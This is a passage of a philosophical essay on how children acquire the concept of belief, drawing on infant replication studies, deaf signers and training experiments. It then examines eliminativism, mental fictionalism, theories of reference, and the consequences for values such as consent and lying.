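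Kaltefleiter (2022) lists eight such studies, including Southgate's, that researchers have taken as evidence of an early understanding of belief. If these researchers are right, children understand false beliefs long before they can answer the question about Maxi. This would favour theory-theorists who think the concept of belief is inborn or develops very early.

If babies do attribute beliefs, that would also be a problem for Hutto. His hypothesis about stories could survive, since he allows children to have the concept of belief first. But he also thinks nothing in a mind is true or false until the person has language, and a baby who represents a woman as believing that the toy is in the left-hand box seems to be representing something true or false. Hutto can answer that babies keep track of other people without attributing beliefs to them.

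The babies' behaviour has other possible explanations too. They might have learned that people look for things where they last saw them, a rule about behaviour that does not mention beliefs. Psychologists face the same difficulty with chimpanzees, which do badly on non-verbal false-belief tasks but seem, in competitive experiments, to take account of what a rival can see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the results with apes equivocal, and some philosophers doubt that any experiment could rule out explanations that don't involve a theory of mind.

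### Repeating the infant experiments

The more immediate problem is that other researchers have often failed to get the same results. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) tested 160 children aged 24 to 26 months with the original films. Southgate and Csibra took part in the research. Even when the children did not need to consider a false belief, only about half looked to the right place, so the films were not getting them to predict what the actor would do. Kampis and colleagues concluded that the 2007 result can no longer serve as evidence that two-year-olds understand false beliefs, but that their own results do not show whether infants have a theory of mind.

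Results from other methods have also been hard to replicate. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four tests and could not reproduce earlier results with either anticipatory looking or a task in which the child interacts with an adult. Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy looked at 65 published and unpublished replication studies and found that fewer than half fully succeeded. *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?* describes two further attempts, with adults and more realistic films, that did not reproduce the earlier results. Simpler explanations could account for most of where people looked.

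Newer evidence also supports the other side. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, showed toddlers a character who wanted a toy and helpers who opened boxes for the character. If the helpers had seen the toy move, the toddlers preferred the one who opened the box with the toy in it. If they had not, the toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where the toy used to be. The toddlers seemed to give this helper credit for trying, although its false belief had led it to the wrong box.

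The method assumes that toddlers like those who mean to help. A related finding, that infants prefer helpful characters to unhelpful ones, did not replicate when 37 laboratories tested it together. This does not refute Woo's experiment, which used a different situation, but it is a reason to wait for other laboratories to repeat the experiment before relying on its result.

### ManyBabies 2

*Do infants understand false beliefs?* called the question open and asked researchers on all sides to run a large study together. ManyBabies 2 is such a study, and it brought together researchers who had run the original experiments, replicated them, or failed to replicate them. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports its first results, from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults in 47 laboratories.

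The researchers made new animated films of a chase. One character runs through an opaque tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y and hides in a box at one of its two exits. The chaser follows, and the researchers record which exit people look at while the chaser is inside the tunnel. In a pilot study, 68 per cent of toddlers' first looks and 69 per cent of adults' went to the correct exit, so the films did get people to predict where the chaser would come out.

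In the main test, the character hides in one box and then moves to the other. The chaser either sees where it goes or is behind a door until it has settled in the second box. He then enters the tunnel, and the film freezes for four seconds. A viewer who keeps track of what the chaser has seen should look at the correct exit more when the chaser knows where the character is. Viewers might look at that exit even when he doesn't know, because of a general tendency to look towards the hidden character, so the researchers compared the two conditions.

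Adults looked at the correct exit more when the chaser knew. The toddlers did not show this difference.

The researchers first used a film without a false belief, to test the simpler distinction between knowing and not knowing. They planned to add false beliefs later. If where toddlers look does not depend on whether the chaser saw anything, a version with a false belief is unlikely to reveal much about them.

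But the result does not show that toddlers cannot tell the difference. The researchers say in the manuscript, which Zimmer reprints, that a negative result would not justify a firm conclusion. They designed the film to match later films about false beliefs, so its plot had more steps than it needed. They also excluded about 36 per cent of the toddlers they tested, compared with 13 per cent of the adults. Reviewers approved the plan before data collection began, but in February 2026 a university repository still listed the finished report as not refereed.

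Testing more babies will not solve every problem with these experiments. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) include ManyBabies 2 among several projects whose results were null or the opposite of what researchers had predicted. They point out that an infant may look longer because she is surprised, interested or confused, or because she likes what she sees, and that researchers cannot work out which by using a larger sample. Onishi and Baillargeon's conclusion depends on the infants having looked longer because they were surprised.

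For now, theory-theorists who think that the concept of belief is inborn cannot rely much on studies of where babies look, because some of those studies have failed to replicate. These failures don't prove that babies lack the concept.

### A different order in Beijing and Iran

Most of the children in these studies grew up in rich Western countries. Researchers elsewhere have found differences in the order in which children come to understand minds. In 2004 Wellman and David Liu gave American children aged three to five a series of short tasks and found that most children passed them in this order:

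1. **Different desires.** The child likes carrots and a man likes cookies. Which snack will he choose?
2. **Different beliefs.** The child thinks that a cat is in the bushes and a girl thinks that it is in the garage. Where will the girl look?
3. **Access to knowledge.** The child has seen what is in a drawer and a girl has not. Does the girl know what is in it?
4. **False belief.** The child knows that a plaster box contains a toy pig. What will someone who has never looked inside think is in it?
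5. **Hidden emotion.** A boy is upset but does not want his friends to know. How does he feel, and how will he try to look?

In the second task the child does not find out where the cat is, so she only has to accept that two people can disagree. In the fourth she knows that the other person is wrong.

Wellman, Liu and three colleagues gave the tasks to 140 children in Beijing in 2006. These children typically passed the task about access to knowledge before the one about different beliefs. Ameneh Shahaeian and her colleagues found the same order in Iran in 2011, while Australian children passed the two tasks in the opposite order, as American children had. Children in all four countries passed the other tasks in the same order.

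Shahaeian's group suggested that parents in Iran and China emphasize respect for elders and learning what everyone ought to know more, and having one's own opinions less. A child in such a family would hear more about who knows things than about people who disagree. The explanation is plausible because Iran and China have very different languages and religions, but the researchers did not assign children to families, so some other difference between the countries could be responsible.

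This result fits theory-theorists who think children learn from evidence, since children in different countries meet different evidence. It also fits Hutto's view, because adults in different places tell different stories and ask different questions. If a module matured on a fixed schedule, the order should be the same everywhere. But someone who thinks the concepts are inborn can say that all these children have them, and that experience affects only how soon they can use each one. Simulation theorists could say that children in different places practice setting aside different parts of their own point of view.

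### Deaf children who learn to sign late

About nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom cannot sign well when the child is young. Children whose parents cannot sign well may follow very little conversation about what people think, though they see plenty of what people do. Studying them therefore tests the role of language better than studying most other children.

In 1995 Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal found that most of the deaf Australian children they tested, aged 8 to 13, failed a false-belief task that hearing children usually pass by five. Brenda Schick and her colleagues tested 176 deaf children in 2007 and found that those with deaf parents, who had signed with them from birth, did as well as hearing children of the same age, so deafness itself was not the cause. Deaf children of hearing parents were behind even on tasks that required very little language,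 so they were not just failing to understand the question.

Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas studied a more extreme case in Nicaragua. Deaf people there had no common sign language until children began to create one at new schools in the late 1970s. The first pupils grew up with an early version that had few signs for mental states. Pyers and Senghas tested some of these pupils as adults, using picture stories that needed little language. The adults did not show an understanding of false belief, but younger signers, who had learned a richer version of the language, did. Over the next two years, some of the older group learned more signs for mental states, and their understanding of false belief improved too.

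These adults had dealt with other people for more than twenty years, which was ample time to work out the idea of false belief if watching what people do were enough. So the result counts against theory-theorists who think that children need only observation, and against those who think that the full concept matures with little help. It is compatible with the idea that people learn a theory from conversation. Goldman could say that the adults needed language to learn how often people's points of view differ, or to report the results of their simulations.

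Neither group of studies shows that *stories* are what matters. Children who miss stories because they learn to sign late also miss arguments, explanations, gossip and grammar. Hutto counts several of these as narrative, so the findings fit his view, but they do not show that he is right about which part of conversation matters.

### Training

Researchers can separate these influences better by training children. In 2003 Heidemarie Lohmann and Michael Tomasello worked with 138 three-year-olds who did not yet fully understand that beliefs can be false. They used misleading objects, such as a pen that looks like a flower. Some children talked with an adult about what the object seemed to be and what it really was. Others heard sentences of the form "You think that it is a flower". A third group got both kinds of training, and a fourth handled the objects while the adult said almost nothing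 about them.

The children who had both kinds of training improved most. Each kind also helped by itself, but handling the objects with almost no talk did not, so seeing that appearances were misleading was not enough. Children can learn about false belief from a few conversations that are not stories in the usual sense, though an account of someone's mistake could count as a very short story.

In 2004, Joan Peskin and Janet Astington tested the effect of adding words such as "think" and "know" to children's stories. Over four weeks, adults read picture books to children of about four and five, and one group heard versions with the added words. These children began to use such words more, but the other group improved more at explaining actions based on false beliefs. Peskin and Astington suggested that the children in this second group had to work out for themselves what the characters were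 thinking.

This helps Hutto answer Tollefsen's objection that children's books contain few mental verbs. If children learn more when the text leaves out the characters' thoughts, the missing verbs may not matter. But it also weakens Hutto's own example, a summary of Little Red Riding Hood that states what she thinks and wants at every step. And a child who works out a character's thoughts for herself may be applying a theory or running a simulation.

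Children usually distinguish "know" from "think" in verbal tests at four or five, but Zimmer and her colleagues found that toddlers of 27 months already respond differently to the two words and favour the speaker who says "know". These toddlers may have learned only that people who say "know" are usually right, without yet understanding what knowledge is.

### Autism and brain imaging

Many psychologists once thought that autism was good evidence for a theory-of-mind module. In a 1985 study by Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith, a doll called Sally leaves a marble in her basket and Anne moves it to a box. Most autistic children said Sally would look in the box, while most other children, including children with Down's syndrome, did not. This suggested that a separate mechanism for understanding minds might be impaired while other abilities were not. But Zimmer notes in a review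 that some autistic children passed in every such study, and that in several studies autistic adults did as well as anyone else on tests of this kind. Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau found that different tests of theory of mind often disagree with one another and do not predict how people get on socially. The tests are therefore poor evidence that autistic people lack a particular module.

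Brain imaging has not settled the matter either. In 2003 Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher identified the temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain above the ears, as important for thinking about other people's mental states. The region on the right side responds more when a character in a story believes or wants something unexpected, but does not respond to other social facts about people. This selectivity appears only between the ages of about six and eleven, well after most children pass the false-belief task, which is a little surprising if a finished module or theory is in place by four. The scans do not show whether the region is applying a theory, running a simulation or using what someone has learned from stories.

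### What the evidence can decide

The language studies count most clearly against the idea that children understand false belief without much help from other people. This is a problem for some theory-theorists but not all, since children might learn a theory from conversation. Evidence that children find their own past beliefs as hard to identify as other people's beliefs counts mainly against Goldman's kind of simulation. The tests of whether adults can predict unexpected quirks in people's behavior count against simulation more generally, although the best-known result is weak. To test the strong version of Hutto's hypothesis, researchers would need children who have plenty of conversation but hear few accounts of why people acted, and such children may not exist.

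All three accounts can explain why children start to pass the false-belief task at around four, because something important to each account could develop at that age. All three are also compatible with the brain having regions that respond when people think about minds. The task is also limited because the child only watches a scene and answers questions about it, whereas in daily life she could ask Maxi what he is doing. It may therefore reveal little about how often children think about beliefs when they deal with people.

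None of this evidence shows whether beliefs exist. Maxi is a puppet and has no beliefs, but children pass the test by saying that he thinks the chocolate is in the first cupboard, and the experimenters mark this correct because it is true in the story. The test measures whether a child uses the concept of belief as adults do, and she could learn to do that perfectly even if no real person had beliefs.

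Using a real boy instead of a puppet would not solve this problem. The boy would look in the first cupboard in both of the imaginary worlds used to test Lewis's definition, including the one without beliefs. Children in both worlds could pass the test at four.

Nearly everyone has the concept of belief, but how much weight this carries as evidence depends on how children acquire the concept. If every child worked it out independently, their agreement would be some evidence that it fits the facts, at least the facts about behaviour. If they learn it largely from adults, as the studies of deaf people suggest, their agreement is weaker evidence for beliefs because they did not reach it independently, but it is not evidence against them.

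## Whether beliefs could turn out not to exist without any theory to refute

Whether children get the concept of belief from a theory, from pretending or from stories, they end up with the concept. William Ramsey thinks this is all that an eliminativist needs. In his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which he revised in 2024, he states the case for eliminativism in two claims, neither of which mentions a theory:

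1. People share concepts of mental states, and these set requirements that anything must meet to count as a belief, a desire and so on.
2. Nothing in the world comes close to meeting those requirements.

If both claims are true, there are no beliefs or desires. Ramsey gives the example of cherubs, which presumably don't belong to any quasi-scientific theory, but that is no reason to think they might exist.

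Someone could object that cherubs did belong to a theory of sorts, because theologians once ranked the cherubim among the angels. But a child who has only seen plump, winged infants painted on a church ceiling knows roughly what a cherub would have to be without knowing any theology. If she asks whether cherubs really exist, the answer is still no.

People who predict one another by simulation, or who learned about reasons from stories, could still be wrong to think that anyone has beliefs. Ramsey concludes that the objection that everyday talk of beliefs is not a theory does little harm to eliminativism.

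However, an eliminativist who stops treating folk psychology as a theory also loses several of Churchland's arguments. Those arguments fault folk psychology for stagnating and for failing to explain sleep and mental illness, but a concept, such as that of a cherub, can't stagnate and isn't expected to explain such things. In *Troubles with the Natural-Kind Approach*, Hensel objects to treating the dispute as one about the concept alone. On his reading, Churchland's main point was that people are justified in accepting that beliefs exist only if folk psychology is successful and roughly true. If that is doubtful, they should drop beliefs from their picture of the world, whatever the word "belief" refers to. Hensel says the claim that "belief" refers to nothing "flies in the face of reason" when taken by itself.

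Ramsey's version is therefore easier to state than Churchland's but harder to support, because someone who relies on the concept of belief alone has to show that nothing in people is even close to a belief. Churchland could instead try to show that people's reasons for thinking that beliefs exist are poor.

### What a belief would have to be

Ramsey says that his first claim is not very controversial, and most philosophers would agree that the concept of belief sets some requirements, though they disagree about which ones. In 1991 Stich reported in *Do True Believers Exist?* that Andy Clark required a true believer to have a conscious mental life and to grasp the concepts that make up the belief. On this view, a dog that has no concept of a landlord could not believe that the landlord is at the door. Stich thought that Clark would also require that one could say which belief caused an action.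 Ramsey, Stich and Garon had required more, namely separate inner states, while Horgan and Graham require little beyond the right behaviour.

This makes the eliminativist's task awkward. Even if he shows that nothing meets one list of requirements for belief, opponents can reply that the concept never included the requirement that wasn't met.

Simulation theorists would draw up different lists. On Goldman's account, people understand what a belief is partly by noticing their own, so a belief has to be the kind of state that they notice. This requirement might not be met, even though people surely notice something. Churchland warned that people who find beliefs by introspection may be like people who once "saw" demonic spirits. Keith Frankish similarly thinks that introspection presents conscious experience as having qualities it lacks. There may be no beliefs if a belief must be as introspection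 presents it, but if it only has to be whatever introspection is responding to, almost any inner state could count as one.

Heal holds that people understand someone's thoughts by thinking about the same subject and seeing what follows. This suggests that a believer's thoughts must be connected in ways others can follow. Anna seems to meet that requirement whenever her remarks and actions make sense.

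A child who learns about reasons from stories such as Little Red Riding Hood picks up something close to the platitudes Lewis started from. Hutto and Lewis disagree about how people learn and use the concept of belief, but they could agree on most of what a belief has to be.

Some of the evidence for the claim that nothing comes close to being a belief concerns content, or what a belief is about. Nearly everyone requires a belief to be about something, and Alexander Rosenberg has argued that nothing in the brain is about anything. Content is puzzling because a belief can be about unicorns, which don't exist, and can be mistaken. What a belief is about also seems to explain what a person does, though it is hard to see how it could cause anything in her brain. Other philosophers have tried to explain how a brain state gets its content from the things it regularly occurs with, from a structure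 it shares with them, or from the job for which it evolved. None of these explanations has won general agreement, but something can be real before anyone can explain it, as magnetism was.

Anthony Chemero and others try to explain intelligent behaviour without inner representations, by treating a creature and its surroundings as a single system. For example, a fielder can catch a ball by running so that the ball keeps to a steady course in his view, without working out where it will land. Clark and Josefa Toribio reply that such explanations are unlikely to work for tasks like planning, which they call "representation-hungry". When Anna tiptoes away from the door because she owes two months' rent, nothing on the landing indicates that she owes it. People rely most on talk of beliefs in such cases, where the evidence against inner representations is weakest.

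### Belief talk as make-believe

Mental fictionalists think that people who talk about beliefs are engaging in a kind of make-believe, so the concept of belief sets no requirements on inner states. Tamás Demeter, Ted Parent and Adam Toon published a collection of essays on the view in 2022, and Toon defended it in his book *Mind as Metaphor* in 2023. According to Srivastava (2025), in *Rethinking Mental Language*, Toon's book claims that talk about the mind is more like storytelling than like literal description of what is inside people.

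In *Fictionalism and intentionality*, Toon changes the ending of Sellars's myth. His Jones gives people metaphors rather than a theory, such as memory as an inner notebook, reasoning as an inner argument and desire as an inner shopping list. He also tells them that none of these things exist.

Toon takes his account of metaphor from the philosopher Kendall Walton. Someone who says "George's money troubles are a heavy burden on him" pretends that George is carrying a load. In doing so, she makes claims about George, for instance that he is overdrawn and lies awake at night. If he has just won the lottery, what she says is false. Similarly, someone who says that Tom believes the train to Exeter leaves at 12.03 pretends that Tom has the time written in an inner notebook. In doing so, she claims that Tom behaves in certain ways, such as hurrying to the platform at 12.02 and saying "12.03" if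 anyone asks. If he strolls off to the waiting room instead, her claim is false.

Particular statements about beliefs can therefore be wrong, but brain scientists could not show that all of them are. According to Ramsey, an eliminativist thinks that saying Anna has a belief is like saying in the fourteenth century that she is possessed by a demon, while a fictionalist thinks it is more like a commentator saying that an athlete is "on fire". A doctor who finds no burns on the athlete has not shown that the commentator was wrong.

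In the imaginary world where hundreds of separate systems produce people's behaviour, Anna still acts as if she carried a note saying that someone is at the door, so Toon would presumably say that she believes it. He calls it misleading to say simply that fictionalists deny mental states, because they deny that people have representations in their heads but accept the patterns in behaviour that talk of beliefs picks out. If he is right, people meet the requirements for having beliefs every day, and the argument from cherubs fails.

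Ramsey doubts that people are pretending when they talk about beliefs and desires. He imagines a defence lawyer who says that her client can't have acted on the beliefs and desires the prosecution alleges, because such states aren't real and never cause behaviour. Most people would find this defence absurd. Ramsey thinks that if such talk were make-believe, they shouldn't find it absurd.

The absurdity alone does not count against fictionalism. It would be just as absurd for a lawyer to say that her client can't have acted out of a broken heart because his cardiologist found nothing wrong with his heart. But the judge would tell this lawyer that nobody meant the broken heart literally. She would hardly say that about the allegation that the first lawyer's client wanted his uncle dead and thought the tea was poisoned, because the prosecution did mean it literally.

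Toon could say that people use many figures of speech without noticing, which is plausible for "it slipped my mind" or "I'll file that away". But anyone who talks of filing a thought away will readily admit that there is no filing cabinet, while people don't readily admit that nobody literally thinks anything. As Ramsey says, it is hard to see how they could take part in a game of make-believe without knowing it.

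A more cautious fictionalist could recommend that people pretend there are beliefs, rather than claim that they already do. On this view, if science suggests that beliefs don't exist, people should keep talking about them as they talk about Sherlock Holmes. The judge's reply doesn't count against this proposal, which is only advice about the future. But the advice assumes that what people now say about beliefs could turn out to be false, so it offers a way to keep talking about beliefs if eliminativism is true, but no defence against eliminativism.

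### Whether pretending takes a mind

Pretending also seems to require a mind. A child who pretends that her doll is crying apparently imagines that it is and knows that it isn't. If there are no mental states, there is no imagining, and so no pretence. Critics of fictionalism call this problem "cognitive collapse".

Toon considers this problem for fictionalism worse than the charge that eliminativists refute themselves. An eliminativist claims only that there are no mental states, and the supposed contradiction lies in asserting this. A fictionalist also claims that talk about mental states is a fiction, and that claim itself seems to refer to something mental.

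Toon could reply that imagining is real too, as a pattern in behaviour. But he explains talk about mental states by saying that people pretend. If pretending involved imagining, his explanation of talk about imagining would be circular. So he tries to explain pretence without mentioning mental states. An actor playing Inspector Goole near the end of a long tour of J. B. Priestley's *An Inspector Calls* may say his lines while planning his weekend. The actor imagines nothing about Goole, and may even agree with some of what Goole says, but he is still pretending to be him. Toon concludes that pretence is a public activity with rules, like putting on a play.

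Toon needs a similar account of language, because he can't say that words get their meaning from the thoughts behind them. He borrows one from the philosopher John Haugeland, in which things acquire proper uses when members of a community reward one another for acting alike and punish those who don't. A screwdriver is for turning screws, and a certain sound might likewise be for naming a certain animal. Toon admits that this is only a sketch, and that fictionalism is not itself a theory of meaning or of pretence.

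Ramsey doubts that an account of behaviour could cover everything about make-believe, or could tell a figurative statement from a literal one. The actor's case seems to support him, but plenty of public signs show that the actor is pretending. He is on a stage, people have bought tickets, and nobody asks to see his warrant card. A witness who swears that the defendant knew the gun was loaded is under different rules, which require her to tell the literal truth. So if public rules make something pretence, most talk about beliefs doesn't look like pretence. One sign in the fictionalist's favour is that nobody expects a surgeon to find a notebook in Tom's head, though people do expect Tom's belief to have made him hurry.

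Toon also argues that inner representations could not exist. Maps and sentences represent things because of social conventions, and no convention governs what is inside a person's head. He concludes that the everyday idea of an inner representation is incoherent. The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger called such ideas "real fictions". His examples included the atom as some nineteenth-century physicists described it, a point with no size that nevertheless carried forces. He thought nobody could make sense of such a thing, though physicists found it useful.

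If this argument worked, nobody would need to study the brain to find out whether it contains representations. But people often extend an idea beyond the cases in which they learned it. Waves in the sea need water, but physicists speak without contradiction of light waves, which can cross empty space. Sellars's Jones said that inner speech makes no sound, and he could have added that it follows no conventions. Toon allows that scientists may one day develop a technical notion of inner representation that does make sense, but he thinks it debatable whether the things it described would be beliefs.

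### How much error a word survives

Whether beliefs could turn out not to exist depends on how different something can be from what people expected of beliefs and still be a belief. Lewis held that it must fit those expectations nearly enough. His view is a version of the description theory of reference, on which a word refers to whatever fits most of what people say in using it. On the causal-historical theory, associated with Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, a word refers to whatever its use traces back to. For example, people once wrongly thought that water was an element, but they were still talking about water, because they used the word for the stuff in rivers and wells.

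William Lycan prefers the causal-historical theory, so he can give up much of what common sense says about beliefs without denying that beliefs exist. In a passage Stich quotes, Lycan says the word "belief" "points dimly toward a natural kind that we have not fully grasped". A natural kind is a class that reflects a real division in nature, such as gold or tigers.

Suppose that scientists discover a brain state, R, that carries information about a person's surroundings. When people have said that someone believed something, that person has nearly always been in state R. But R lasts only a few seconds, has no effect on what the person infers, and influences her actions only slightly. On the description theory, nothing fits what people say about beliefs, so there are none, and Anna never believed that someone was at the door. On the causal-historical theory, R is what people have been talking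 about all along, so Anna did have a belief, and people were wrong to think that beliefs last for years and explain most of what anyone does. Supporters of the two theories could agree about every fact concerning R and still disagree about whether beliefs exist.

Each theory gives bad results in its simplest form. Stich points out that the first implies that almost nothing exists, because almost every current theory contains some mistakes, and that the second makes it hard to deny that phlogiston exists.

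The causal-historical theory is also harder to apply to "belief" than to "water", because people could point to water before they knew what it was, but nobody has ever pointed to a belief. The word might have begun as a name for whatever inner state makes people act in certain ways. In the world of many systems, no single state does that, so the word's history would not connect it to any particular state. Even a philosopher who agreed with Lycan about reference might therefore have to admit that nobody in that world believes anything.

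Hensel thinks that defenders of beliefs have misused the idea that "belief" names a natural kind. One defender gives an account of what beliefs are like, and a critic shows that nothing fits it. Another defender then says that beliefs exist anyway, because they never needed the missing feature. If defenders can do this with every feature, Hensel says, the debate has no content.

One of his examples begins with J. Christopher Jenson, who argues that a scientifically useful notion of belief has two requirements. Each belief must be stored as a single state that affects both what a person says and what she does, and most of her beliefs must be consistent with one another. Jenson thinks no inner state is likely to meet both requirements. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, answering a different critic, hold that people store beliefs in separate places. A host might believe in one part of his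 mind that Marty loves cheesecake and in another that Marty hates it, and so say one thing and act on the other. A defender of beliefs could therefore reject Jenson's requirements without giving up beliefs.

Hensel would stop such moves by tying the concept of belief to psychological laws again. His complaint seems fair against someone who gives up a requirement only to save the word. It is less fair here, because Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer the idea of separate storage in exchange, which Hensel himself says can help to explain experimental results.

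### Stich's change of mind

When Stich wrote with Ramsey and Garon in 1990, he thought that the right theory of reference must be less demanding than the simplest description theory but more demanding than Lycan's. A year later he decided that there was no right theory for such cases. He concluded that "there are no beliefs" is probably neither true nor false, because nothing determines how bad a theory has to be before its words refer to nothing. If the sentence were definitely true or false, he thought, it would probably be uninteresting. On the simplest description theory, for instance, it would be true merely because common sense has made some mistakes about the mind, and nobody ever doubted that it had.

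In *Deconstructing the Mind*, Stich (1996) argues that even if the sciences develop just as eliminativists predict, no argument from those developments shows that beliefs don't exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, part of his case is that people have conflicting intuitions about what words refer to in imaginary examples. He doubts that anyone could find a principled way to decide between these intuitions.

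Some earlier philosophers had similar doubts. W. V. O. Quine asked in 1960 whether materialists who talk only about states of the body are rejecting mental states or explaining what they are, and he suggested that there is no real difference. Tümkaya (2026), in *Method Before Ontology*, reports that Richard Rorty developed this view with examples from the history of science. Rorty thought that when people say science has eliminated one thing but explained another, they mostly reveal how they feel about the two changes. He said that someone could in principle deny that there are tables, and that people don't do so because it would be inconvenient.

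Ramsey replies that Stich's argument counts against both sides, since "there are beliefs" would be no more definite than "there are no beliefs". He also thinks it proves too much, because people have conflicting intuitions about what counts as a cause or a person, and philosophers still use those distinctions. And eliminativists don't need an agreed theory of reference. They need only the fact that some words have turned out to refer to nothing, which Ramsey says few people would deny of "demon" or "black bile".

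These examples show that some words refer to nothing, but they don't show that the question of whether a word refers to anything always has an answer. Some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't, but no exact number of hairs separates them. Hardly anyone would deny that beliefs exist if scientists found states that did nearly everything people expect of beliefs, or that Anna has none if she turned out to be a puppet. But if scientists found R, Stich may be right that there would be nothing further to discover, and people would have to choose whether to keep using the word "belief".

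### Revising beliefs and dropping the category

Scientists could also find that common sense is right about some features of beliefs and wrong about others. John Bickle has defended this possibility since 1992, under names such as "revisionary physicalism".

The idea of belief might be revised in this way. Scientists might find that Anna was in an inner state that was about a visitor and helped send her to the peephole. They might also find that such states come in degrees, and that people often store the same information several times over, as the host did with Marty and the cheesecake. People would then have to give up the idea that Anna either has a belief or lacks it, and that she has only one belief on each subject. "She went because she thought someone was there" would still be true, though less exact than people had supposed.

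Scientists may also stop using a category while accepting that its members exist. Paul Griffiths argued in 1997 that psychologists should do this with emotion, because he thinks the everyday word covers three kinds of thing. Some emotions, such as fear and anger, can be quick, automatic reactions with an evolutionary history. Others, such as jealousy and shame, depend much more on thought, and a third group are social constructions. Different mechanisms almost certainly produce them, so a law about emotion in general would be unlikely to hold for them all. Griffiths compares the word with "jade", which jewellers use for two different minerals. Edouard Machery makes a similar argument about concepts. Psychologists use "concept" for information about typical members of a category, for memories of particular members, and for small theories about the category, and he thinks they should study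 these separately.

Both philosophers have described their views as forms of eliminativism. In *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, Ramsey (2021) thinks they shouldn't, because neither denies that people are sometimes afraid or have concepts. He calls what they recommend "category dissolution". He finds it ironic that philosophers who want psychologists to stop putting different things under one label have themselves put two very different views under the label "eliminativism". His encyclopedia entry gives the example of "consumption", a word doctors no longer use even though it referred to a real disease, which they now call tuberculosis.

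Ramsey also reports that many people doubt the arguments for dropping such categories. Memory and inference seem to be as mixed as emotion, but few psychologists want to do without them.

Tümkaya answers that Ramsey has misunderstood eliminativism. On his reading of Quine, Feyerabend, Rorty and Stich, eliminativism is primarily a method for deciding when to revise, replace or retire psychological ideas in light of successful science. Griffiths and Machery apply that method, so he counts them as eliminativists. The method may lead to claims that something does not exist, but it doesn't have to.

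Tümkaya may well be right about the history. But the method does not settle whether Anna believed someone was at the door, because people who follow it can reach either answer. Griffiths can recommend dropping "emotion" and still say Anna was afraid of her landlord. For someone who wants to know whether beliefs exist, Ramsey's distinction is more useful, whichever view gets the name.

Ramsey also applies the distinction to Stich's 1983 book, *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science: The Case Against Belief*. Stich argued that psychologists should stop classifying mental states by what they are about, which is how people classify them when they talk of beliefs. Ramsey says that this was not truly eliminativist, because the states in the new classification would still be much like beliefs.

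Suppose that psychologists come to distinguish momentary expectations, stored information and judgements put into words, and that they stop using the word "belief" because no law covers all three. They might conclude that Anna went to the peephole because of a momentary expectation of a visitor. Her friend, who hasn't heard about the new classification, still says that Anna thought someone was there. He is right, just as a jeweller who calls a ring jade is right whether the stone is jadeite or nephrite.

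## What would become of values stated in terms of belief and desire

Surgeons ask patients whether they understand an operation and want it. They could go on doing so if psychologists only stopped using the word "belief", but if there are no beliefs or desires at all, it is much less clear what the surgeons are asking about.

Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, quote Fodor's warning that the collapse of commonsense psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". He thought that perhaps only commonsense physics is as central to how people think.

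Stich and Ravenscroft describe some of what we would lose. Historians ask whether Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy. If nobody wants or thinks anything, neither explanation can be right. Philosophers who ask which beliefs are justified would have no beliefs to assess. Anthropologists who disagree about whether fear and disgust are universal or socially constructed would be arguing about things that don't exist. And therapists couldn't help anyone by removing irrational beliefs or uncovering subconscious desires.

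Most of these losses would be to inquiry. A historian who stopped explaining Lincoln's actions by his reasons would have to write a different book, but she would not have to change how she treats people. For consent and honesty, it is harder to separate the theory from how people should behave.

### The missing premise

We can reconstruct the argument from elimination to lost values as follows:

1. Some values are framed in terms of what people believe and want. For example, a surgeon should operate only on patients who understand the operation and are willing to have it.
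2. Nothing in the world answers to the words "believe" and "want".
3. So these values have no object, and there is nothing for the surgeon to respect or violate.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two unless the value can pick out its object only through words for beliefs and desires, and that is not true of every value people describe in such words.

Doctors once explained melancholy by an excess of black bile. Black bile doesn't exist, but Tümkaya remarks that people still call one another melancholic. A doctor who wanted to help melancholic patients could still do so after the theory failed, because he could recognise them by their misery. If he had wanted to balance the four humours for its own sake, he would have been left without a goal.

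A set of lecture notes, *Churchland's Eliminativism*, warns against a cruder version of the argument: if folk psychology is true, people obey certain norms; folk psychology is false; therefore, people don't obey those norms. This is a fallacy, like arguing that the street must be dry because rain would have made it wet and it hasn't rained. Somebody may have washed the street. The argument with the missing premise avoids the fallacy, because its premise is that a value has an object only if there are beliefs or desires. But we then have to check whether that is true of each value.

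### Welfare, lies and pain

Neither Fodor nor Churchland sorts values by how they depend on mental states. One way to do it is to distinguish three cases:

1. A belief or desire may be part of what people value. On one theory of welfare, someone's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants.
2. A value may apply only where there are beliefs or desires, as with consent, lying, promising and criminal intent.
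3. Beliefs and desires may only be evidence of what people value. A nurse who wants to relieve a patient's pain may ask him what he wants, but it is the pain she cares about.

If there are no desires, the theory that welfare is satisfied desire implies that nobody's life has ever gone well or badly. It seems more reasonable to reject the theory than to accept this. A man lying in a ditch with a broken leg is badly off whatever neuroscientists discover, so not getting what he wants can't be all that makes him badly off.

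Claims about the welfare of machines can depend on desire in the same way. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that, on many theories of mental states, some existing AI systems have the kind of mental life that welfare requires. If a desire is whatever roughly fits the platitudes about desire, a program that pursues goals might have desires. If nothing fits them, we can't credit programs or people with welfare on the grounds that they have desires.

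Elimination would have opposite effects on the rules about lying and consent. To lie is, roughly, to say what one believes to be false in order to deceive. If there are no beliefs, nobody has ever broken the rule against lying or ever could. But the rule that surgeons may operate only with consent would forbid every operation, since no patient could give it. It would be absurd to conclude that people may say anything they like and that all surgery must stop, so anyone who accepted elimination would surely look for new rules instead.

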